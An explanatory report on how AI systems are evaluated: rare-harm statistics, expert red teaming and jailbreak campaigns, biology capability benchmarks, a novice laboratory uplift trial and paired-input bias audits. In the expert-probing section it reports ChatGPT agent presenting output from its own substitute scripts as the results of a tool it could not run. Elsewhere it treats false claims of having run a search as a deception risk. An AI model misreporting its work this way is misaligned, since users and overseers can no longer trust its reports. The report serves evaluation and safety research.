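The right limit depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and who regards releasing the worse model as 100 times as bad as delaying the better one. This regulator needs 915 clean trials before approving the release. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the regulator needs 92,097. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the practical maximum and concludes that, for sufficiently rare harms, developers should stop building larger question sets and look for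 other kinds of evidence. Cheaper computing could raise that maximum, but a harm ten times rarer would still require ten times as many trials.

### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate may offer little protection against somebody who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

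For a 2% chance and 50 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models with public weights, without using tricks to bypass their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had produced at least one. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the replies, and with this many samples even rare scoring errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once, even if every reply were harmless.

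The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance. Suppose the 2% is an average over 50 prompts, of which one always works and 49 never do. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 50 times succeeds only 2% of the time, but someone who tries all 50 once is certain to succeed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each query its own probability, so the chance of at least one failure becomes

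1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so testers can forecast failures that a test is too small to show. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

These methods usually need more than black-box access. Jones and colleagues relied mainly on output probabilities. Angell and colleagues also developed a method that needs only a tenth to a twentieth of the usual samples, but it requires altering the model's internal activity. An expert who sees only outputs can't use it and has to send the full number of queries.

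### Variants of one scenario are not independent trials

Testers often reach a large number of trials by rewording a few scenarios. Suppose the hospital's 300 cases are really 12 scenarios in 25 wordings each. If the chatbot recognises a heart attack in one wording, it will probably do so in most of the others, so the extra wordings add less information than new scenarios would. A standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect,

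1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even with a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 300 trials are then worth about 88, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. If all the variants of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 12 real trials and the limit would be 22%. Kaur treats the design effect as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the reported figure.

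This mistake can make the margin of error much too narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one set of 5,200 scored replies that came from only eight distinct prompts. On a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The average score stays the same, so a suspiciously narrow margin of error may be the only sign a reader sees.

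Repeating the same question has a similar limit. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by 60%. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds, and reducing it further requires new questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) adds that the usual corrections for related questions can fail on small test sets, which is another reason to write more scenarios.

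### An expert's search is not a sample of ordinary use

Suppose an emergency doctor spends an afternoon trying to mislead the hospital's chatbot, choosing each message based on the last reply, and gets 12 dangerous answers from 60 messages. This proves that the chatbot can fail and shows how. But the 20% failure rate doesn't estimate how often it would fail with ordinary patients, because the doctor looked for weaknesses and kept exploiting them.

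OpenAI's data show that hand-picked prompts can be misleading. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common with a new model. The first used prompts that had previously caused failures. The second took ordinary ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the first method predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, while the second did so 92% of the time. The second method still made large errors in estimating the rate itself. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one type of cheating 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Outside experts rarely have a developer's conversation logs, but the team found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions.

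An unsuccessful search is just as easy to misread. If the doctor's 60 messages had produced no failures, the rule of three would not apply, because each message depended on the ones before it. Kaur counts the whole afternoon as one trial. How much that trial shows depends on how often the same doctor would find a failure in a chatbot known to be unsafe and in one known to be safe. If those rates were 90% and 10%, finding no failures would divide the odds that the chatbot is unsafe by nine. If they were 90% and 85%, it would cut the odds by only a third. Kaur says laboratories often build models with a known dangerous ability but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

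*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to draw valid conclusions from an adaptive search. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the system falls short of a required standard in some sizeable group of cases. If the standard is 83% correct and the tester bets that the true figure is 63%, each correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76, and each error multiplies it by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.18. If the system meets the standard in every group, the stake does not grow on average, whichever groups the tester picks, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the stake does reach 20, the tester can stop and reject the claim that the system meets the standard in every group.

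Zhou and colleagues tried the approach on a language-model system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% standard, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. At 58%, the betting test described above would need about 20 cases to show that the system falls below the standard. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The guarantee holds only if the tester draws each case at random from the chosen group, so it would not cover messages a doctor writes to be as hard as possible. A pass also depends on how well the auditor searches. In simulations, systems with a known weakness often passed when the search strategy was weaker.

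### Issues that outputs can address

The right procedure depends on whether the decision will be based on what a system can do, how often it does something, or whether it treats people differently.

| Issue | Observable output | Suitable procedure | What outputs cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biological or cyber ability | Correct answers to practical laboratory questions, or working attacks on isolated test software | Expert-written tasks on a helpful-only model, with a model of known ability for comparison | Whether a person could carry out the work, and whether better prompting would reveal more |
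| Unequal treatment | Different scores or selection rates | Realistic applications to estimate rates, and paired-input tests to isolate one feature | Whether the developer intended the difference |
| Clinical error | A missed warning sign or a misread note | A random sample of real cases, reported by subgroup, then a search within the weak ones | Whether staff would catch the error before it harmed a patient |
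| Harmful advice | A reply that breaks a written rule | Ordinary messages to estimate the rate, and repeated attempts to find rare failures | Whether users would follow the advice |
| Leaked personal data | Private details that the prompt did not contain | The opening words of records from the training data, with records from outside it as a control | Whether other prompts would extract more, and, without known training records, whether the model memorised a detail or guessed it |
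| Deception | A statement that contradicts a record, such as a claim to have run a search | Comparison of many replies with logs of what the system did | Whether the false statement was strategic or a mistake |

Two of these procedures need more than the system's replies. To check for leaks, the tester also needs some training records, and checking a claim about a search requires activity logs. Cen and Alur likewise expect privacy audits to require more knowledge of the model than queries provide.

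Even with the right procedure, the scoring rule may measure something slightly different from the issue being tested. In one of their tests, Jones and colleagues asked models about dangerous chemical and biological substances and counted a reply as useful if it contained a particular keyword. This rule is easy to apply to thousands of replies, but a reply can contain the keyword and still give instructions that would not work.

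## Expert probing and expert-written tests

Someone with laboratory experience can often tell whether a model's instructions would work, because they know which steps tend to fail and what the failure looks like. Specialists can use this knowledge to question a model directly, or to write questions that others can reuse on later models.

### What a specialist adds

Specialists can set tasks that resemble real work. Many laboratory protocols are easy to find, so a virologist may learn more about a model by describing a failed experiment and asking what went wrong than by asking for a protocol.

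Experts can also recognise an answer that looks right but isn't. When SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, it gave the agent a task that required a specialised protein-design tool. The agent could not install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results, according to OpenAI's system card. A tester unfamiliar with such tools might have recorded a success.

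The hardest judgement is whether an accurate answer gives material help. OpenAI asked experts from Signature Science, which does national-security work in the life sciences, whether ChatGPT agent without its safeguards could help someone design a new biological threat. They found that it summarised the published literature effectively but gave no significant help with design beyond what existing resources offer. A scorer that checked only for accuracy could have rated the same answers highly.

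### OpenAI's panels in 2025

OpenAI recruited seven subject-matter experts with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to probe ChatGPT agent. Each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. After working through their own scenarios, they rated the agent's performance and uplift, and compared the agent with other models and resources they knew.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the experts rated the agent's success at about 7.7 on average. The agent came close to a specialist's level at retrieving information and diagnosing failed experiments, but it did worse at operating software. OpenAI suggests that incomplete responses and technical glitches may explain the difference. If so, a more reliable version of the product could have scored higher with the same biology knowledge.

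The experts thought the agent would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. It could cut days of reading to minutes. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for someone with some experience. The experts were most concerned about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

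OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This decision activated extra safeguards. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level, and described the decision as a precaution after a series of small improvements. The panel was one of seven biological and chemical assessments in the system card. On some of the others, including a set of virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave the panel.

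Less information is public about the expert probing of GPT-5. In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI said that the system cards for both launches included the expert probing. But the biological assessments in the GPT-5 card include no such panel, so readers cannot compare the two models' scores. OpenAI again chose the High level without definitive evidence, mainly to prepare for more capable updates.

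### Expert rounds in 2026

In April 2026, refusals limited what SecureBio's biologists could learn about GPT-5.5. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they had a version that did not refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* concludes that this version gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks (work with both beneficial and harmful applications), although the experts still had to make up for its limited judgement. In April, SecureBio had written only that GPT-5.5 might help experienced actors. Both the model and the access had changed, so the two rounds cannot show how much of the difference in findings came from GPT-5.6 Sol's greater ability.

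Tests of a helpful-only version can also underestimate what a model can do. When SecureBio tested GPT-5, the ordinary version scored 53.7% on practical questions about human pathogens and the helpful-only version scored 42.9%. For the older o3, the scores were 58.3% and 46.0%. On general molecular biology, the two versions of GPT-5 scored almost the same. The extra training that removes refusals may have damaged some abilities, though the two GPT-5 versions also came from different dates. Giving experts both versions would let them check whether the helpful-only one is less capable.

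### How an external red team works

Probing may need only a few experts with one version of a model, while red teaming is often much larger. For GPT-5, OpenAI used more than 400 outside testers and experts, who together spent over 5,000 hours on several campaigns. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises this work.

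Organisers decide which experts to recruit by first asking open questions about the model, including who might cause harm with it and who might be harmed. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it looked more for expertise in misinformation and bias. OpenAI staff usually choose the first topics because they have seen the early results, and the outside experts can then add others.

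Which model version experts should test depends on what the campaign is meant to find out. Early versions can be harder to use and may not show the model's full ability. Only the released product has every safeguard, including account enforcement, but by then the public is already using it.

Testers looking for unknown risks get broad instructions and are free to explore. During red teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature, for example, testers found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. In a structured campaign, the instructions specify the topics, the type of attacker and the form of the results.

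Testers can send many prompts automatically through a programming interface, or use the consumer product to see what an ordinary user would experience. OpenAI also uses special platforms that display several answers side by side.

Testers usually save the prompts and replies, assign a category and a risk level, and explain how they chose that level. The explanation helps staff interpret a "high" rating from a tester they have never met.

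Two of the GPT-5 campaigns show how much a test's design affects the result. In one, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They saw answers from GPT-5 and o3 side by side without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's safer 65% of the time. Hiding the names kept the testers from favouring the newer model. But the result only compares the two models, and an answer that is safer than o3's can still be dangerous.

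In the other campaign, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent ten days looking for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Half had red-teamed OpenAI's models before, and half had backgrounds in computational biology. They shared their discoveries in a chat channel, which made the search more effective but meant that their findings were not independent. After about 380 hours, they had reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these produced information specific enough to be useful in practice, and said that a separate monitor would have blocked all three.

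Few other organisations document this much. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming lacks the formal procedures of cybersecurity, where teams agree on rules of engagement before they begin. They cite a literature review in which none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported this preparatory stage. They also recommend bringing in psychologists, chemists or virologists when the risks require it, and protecting testers from harmful content. To protect testers, Ahmad and colleagues suggest mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

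### Turning findings into repeatable tests

A red team is expensive, and its results apply to one version of one system. To reuse a finding, the developer first decides whether the behaviour breaks an existing rule. If no rule covers it, staff have to write one or reconsider how they want the model to behave. They can then expand the testers' prompts into a larger set.

After testers found ways to make DALL-E 3 produce misleading, sexual and self-harm images, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on their examples. DALL-E 3 receives its requests from a language model, so OpenAI also used GPT-4 to check whether that model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it adequately before any image was generated.

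The same approach lets a company compare successive models. OpenAI kept a set of difficult prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. On these prompts, o3 avoided unsafe answers 82.9% of the time and GPT-5 92.1% of the time. Both were tested without the released product's filters.

Such comparisons can make the newer model look better than it is. If testers keep the prompts that defeated an old model, that model will do badly on them by design, while its successor may have different weaknesses that those prompts miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a test built from automated attacks on earlier models, and says those models' lower scores are expected. Fresh red teaming of the new model would give a fairer comparison.

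### Tests written from experts' own knowledge

Experts can also write a test without first attacking a model. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps so that a model could not rely on having memorised it. They then wrote three questions for each procedure, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. After other experts reviewed the questions, 52 procedures and 156 questions remained.

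Another twelve experts took the test to provide a human baseline. OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. With only twelve scores, this threshold depends heavily on the top two or three.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories and excludes overtly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include images. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) credits the test to Götting and colleagues and describes it as part of a suite by SecureBio and the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

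To get a question right, the model has to select all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones. This makes guessing much harder. With five statements, there are 32 possible selections, so a random selection would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for a question with five options and one correct answer.

| Who took the test | Score on the full VCT |
|---|---|
| Human experts, on questions chosen for their specialities | 22.6% |
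| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 41.4% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. The comparison favors the experts, since each answered questions close to their own field while the models answered all of them. Even so, an expert-level score no longer distinguishes the most capable models, because the openly available Code World Model scored roughly as well as the experts.

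An expert score of about 23% could mean that the answer key is wrong. SecureBio guarded against this by giving ChatGPT agent only those VCT questions that at least one human expert had answered correctly. This rules out questions whose official answer no other specialist would give, though it does not prove that the key is right.

The human baseline also depends on the format. In July 2025, OpenAI reported an average human score of 40% on a version with one correct answer per question. In August, it switched to the select-all version on SecureBio's advice, and the median expert score was 22.1%. A model that scored 30% would have been below the July baseline but above the August one.

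Even the size of the VCT varies between reports. SecureBio counts 322 questions and OpenAI used 350. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 but used only the 107 without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. Comparing two VCT scores therefore requires checking the version, the format and the use of images.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades replies with rubrics rather than a select-all format, because medical advice rarely has a single correct answer. A rubric lists things that a good reply should or should not contain, each worth a number of points. A total of 262 physicians helped write rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, and a language model checks each reply against the rubric for that conversation.

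A long reply has more chances to satisfy the rubric, even if a patient would find it less useful. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' tasks, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains points for shorter replies:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.5 scored 57.2, but its responses averaged 3,818 characters, so it lost about 5.3 points for length and finished at 51.8. GPT-6 Astra's responses were shorter, and it lost 3.5 points.

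| Test (adjusted for length) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The three models score almost the same on the original test but very differently on the professional one. OpenAI believes the original is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, the point at which random variation in the test hides any further improvement. It recommends the professional version because gains on it have predicted gains on other unpublished tests much better than gains on the original have.

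The Astra card compares models only with each other, so a reader cannot tell whether 64.7 is better or worse than a doctor would score. OpenAI corrected Astra's figures 19 days after publication because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

### When experts disagree

A rubric or risk rating can be no better than the judgement it is based on, and specialists often disagree. If two physicians want different things from the same reply, no model can fully satisfy both.

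The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two experts rate the same way, but this can look high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two virologists read 100 replies and each marks ten as materially helpful to an attacker, they might agree on 86 replies while marking only three of the same ones as helpful. Two people who each marked ten at random would agree on about 82, so the virologists' kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. If each had marked half the replies, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

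OpenAI published neither a kappa (a measure of agreement between raters) nor the spread of scores for its ChatGPT agent panel, so an average of 7.7 could mean that all seven experts gave similar scores or very different ones. Its written tests offer indirect evidence of how much experts disagree. On a multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, while the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. On another test, in which 19 scientists corrected faulty protocols, the median score was 42% and the consensus score was 54%. Individuals must often have given different answers, and combining them removed many of the mistakes.

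Developers can reduce the problem by asking several experts to rate the same replies independently and then discuss their differences. HealthBench Consensus is stricter and keeps only examples that at least two physicians have validated. This makes the scores more dependable but also removes contested cases. All three models in the table above score about 95%. Disagreement can also be informative. If six experts see no danger but a seventh, who has worked on exactly that problem, does see one, averaging their scores would hide the most important result.

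### Small panels and narrow instructions

Small panels give imprecise averages. If the seven experts' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval around 7.7 would run from about 6.3 to 9.1. A small panel can also miss a danger completely. If one in five qualified specialists would think of the question that exposes it, a panel of seven would have a 21% chance of including no such specialist.

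Recruiting more people to a panel helps, but few have the right experience. Developers can argue that a small panel is enough for positive findings, because its main purpose is to find out what a model can do and one well-documented demonstration is enough for that. The argument does not extend to negative findings. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, cautions that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

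The team's composition and instructions also affect what it finds. A group of virologists is unlikely to notice a new kind of financial fraud, and testers given a fixed list of topics may miss risks that aren't on it. Open-ended instructions are one remedy, but companies rarely commit to them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 companies, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

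Experts may also misjudge how much a model would help a novice. They fill gaps in its instructions without noticing, and they may overlook the value of an explanation that seems obvious to them but would save a beginner weeks. Asking them to score the model's usefulness to experts and novices separately, as OpenAI did, makes them consider the difference, but only a randomised trial with novices can measure how much the model helps them.

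Finally, the models may surpass the people who judge them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Ahmad and colleagues expected testers to need more and more knowledge to assess risky answers correctly. Experts can get round this by asking about research they have finished but not published, as one of SecureBio's biologists did with GPT-5.5. They can then compare the model's proposal with what happened in the laboratory. But few specialists have a suitable unpublished study, and once it is published, later models may be trained on it.

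## Controlled comparisons: human uplift and unequal treatment

An expert who estimates uplift predicts what other people could do with a model's help. Researchers can test that prediction by giving the model to some people and not to others, then comparing how well they do. They can also check whether a system treats job applicants unequally by comparing its responses to two versions of the same application. Neither experiment requires access to the system's internals.

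### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the AI system. The control group can use whatever people would have otherwise, usually the internet without AI tools. If the control group had no internet, researchers would credit the AI with information that anyone could look up.

Randomly assigning who gets the AI should make the groups similar in talent and experience, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it. Researchers often report the outcome as a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 2 means the AI doubled the success rate.

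Participants only need to type prompts and read replies, although the developer may have to turn off the model's filters first, as it does for expert probing.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind in biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site wanted to know whether language models would help novices carry out the laboratory steps involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

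The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The organisers blocked the internet-only group's access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask other people for help.

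Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks. The tasks were pipetting accurately, growing human cells, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA into a larger molecule), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

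The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. They also recorded success on each task, an intermediate milestone for each, the time taken and the number of attempts. Laboratory measurements such as cell counts and DNA sequencing determined who had succeeded. Two couriers collected the samples under secret codes and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who assessed them could not tell which participants had used AI.

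### Results of the trial

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, AI against internet only (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
| Pipetting | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
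| Cell culture | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

The evidence of a benefit was strongest for cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. AI users also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and participants who were doing badly may have been more likely to stop attending.

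The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the last four tasks, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. In an analysis they devised after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so they could not rule out a small negative effect.

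The null result on the core tasks is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With a 6.6% success rate in the control group, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate.

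Participants' records help explain the results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for cloning they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped the models diagnose failed experiments. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. By the end, the AI group was less convinced that the models helped, while the control group was more convinced that AI would have helped them.

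The organisers also made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the cloning and keeping the tasks separate. Even a high success rate would therefore not have shown that a novice could make a dangerous virus independently.

### Why the result dated quickly

The trial mainly tested models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants only partway through. Developers had released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session.

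The null result was partly due to incorrect advice from the models, not only to participants' lack of practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the participants' conversations. The analysis found that the mid-2025 models had frequently given incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and that such advice had become more accurate by 2026. Only another laboratory trial could show whether better advice leads to more success at the bench.

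Such trials are slow to organise. A member of the trial's team, writing for METR (2026), says it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four frontier models came out while it was running. The writer proposes running trials about twice a year and assessing each model in between with cheaper tests. This would work only if developers could tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they cannot do once they have published its weights.

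Other uplift studies from 2026 used different tasks and comparisons, so they are not direct updates to the laboratory result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to solve biology problems on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer models cannot explain the much larger effect. The problems required no manual skill, and some participants had experience prompting or evaluating language models.

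The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is also less rigorous in some respects. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern instead of a random one. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a trial of this kind can underestimate what a more skilled user would achieve.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports another trial that measured written work, in which biologists with doctorates also benefited from AI. They earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

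Researchers can also measure uplift by comparing two models, with no AI-free control group. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to speed up a model-training program. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Coding gains may not carry over to the laboratory, but a gap this large between two models from the same year shows that uplift estimates can quickly become outdated.

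### What a trial and an expert's estimate can each show

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the Active Site results before they came out. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The respondents expected AI to help much more than it did and overestimated how well novices would do without it.

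An expert probing a model can identify a dangerous answer, explain why it is dangerous and assess a new version within days. But the expert has to guess whether a beginner would ask the right question, notice a mistake and carry out the instructions. A trial measures the combined effect of these three factors. It also gives experts a baseline for checking later estimates.

Trials cannot replace expert judgement in every case. The Active Site trial tested whether novices could follow established laboratory procedures, but some of the most serious concerns involve experienced teams designing something new. Researchers would struggle to recruit enough of these teams, and success is harder to define when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers also cannot let participants attempt the most dangerous work, so experts have to judge how far results from harmless tasks apply to it.

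The two methods sometimes agree. The seven experts who probed ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought that an undergraduate would still lack practical skills, and the laboratory results were broadly consistent with that view. But the experts' ratings from 1 to 10 could not show how many undergraduates would succeed.

### How a paired-input test works

An uplift trial needs two groups of people because someone who has already done a task can't repeat it as a first attempt. But an auditor testing software can submit the same job application repeatedly, changing one detail to see whether the result changes.

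In a paired-input test, the auditor writes a realistic application and makes a copy that differs in one feature, such as a name associated with another ethnic group. The auditor submits both to the AI system and repeats this with many different applications. The method comes from correspondence audits in labour economics, in which researchers send matched, invented applications to human employers and count the replies.

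The same approach works for other decisions. To test a lending system, an auditor can keep the income, debts and credit history the same and change the applicant's marital status. For a medical chatbot, the auditor can describe the same symptoms and change the patient's ethnicity.

The two copies should go to the same version of the system, with the same settings, in separate sessions. If a language model received both in one conversation, it might detect the test and make its answers consistent. Its answers may also vary by chance, so the auditor should include some identical pairs to measure how often this happens.

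### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, with one name typical of group A and the other of group B. The results are as follows.

| | B version selected | B version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A version selected** | 300 | 46 |
| **A version rejected** | 24 | 630 |

The tool selected 34.6% of the A versions and 32.4% of the B versions, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. To judge whether this could be chance, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 70 pairs in which the tool selected one version and rejected the other. If the names made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either group, like the toss of a coin. With *b* pairs favouring only A and *c* favouring only B, the statistic is

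(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (46 − 24)² / 70 ≈ 6.9

The p-value is about 0.009, meaning that if the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 9 of 1,000 tests. The 95% interval for the difference in selection rates is about 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had sent 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 unrelated ones from group B, the same selection rates would have given a p-value of about 0.30. Differences in the applicants' qualifications would have hidden the effect of the names.

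Because the auditor changed only the names, the result is strong evidence that the names affected the tool's decisions on these applications. Some of the 46 outcomes, and perhaps all 24 in the other direction, may be random variation, so the result does not identify 46 individual cases of discrimination. As with reworded test scenarios, the evidence would be much weaker if the auditor had made all 1,000 pairs from 20 original applications. The auditor should also use many names, because a test with one name from each group might show only how the tool treats those two names.

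### What the altered feature may carry

The test shows that the names mattered but not why. A name can suggest a person's age, social class, religion or country of birth as well as their ethnicity. If the names from group B also sounded older, the tool might have been reacting to age. The auditor can choose names that people associate with similar ages and backgrounds, or state the applicant's group directly and see whether the difference remains.

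In medicine, the feature that testers change may be relevant to the decision. A patient's sex changes the likelihood of some illnesses, so giving different advice to a man and a woman with the same symptoms may be good care. Clinicians need to decide before testing which differences the evidence justifies.

A test that changes only the name on a résumé can also miss discrimination. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Swapping names alone might have missed this. The auditor would also have needed to vary clubs, colleges and other details that suggest a person's sex.

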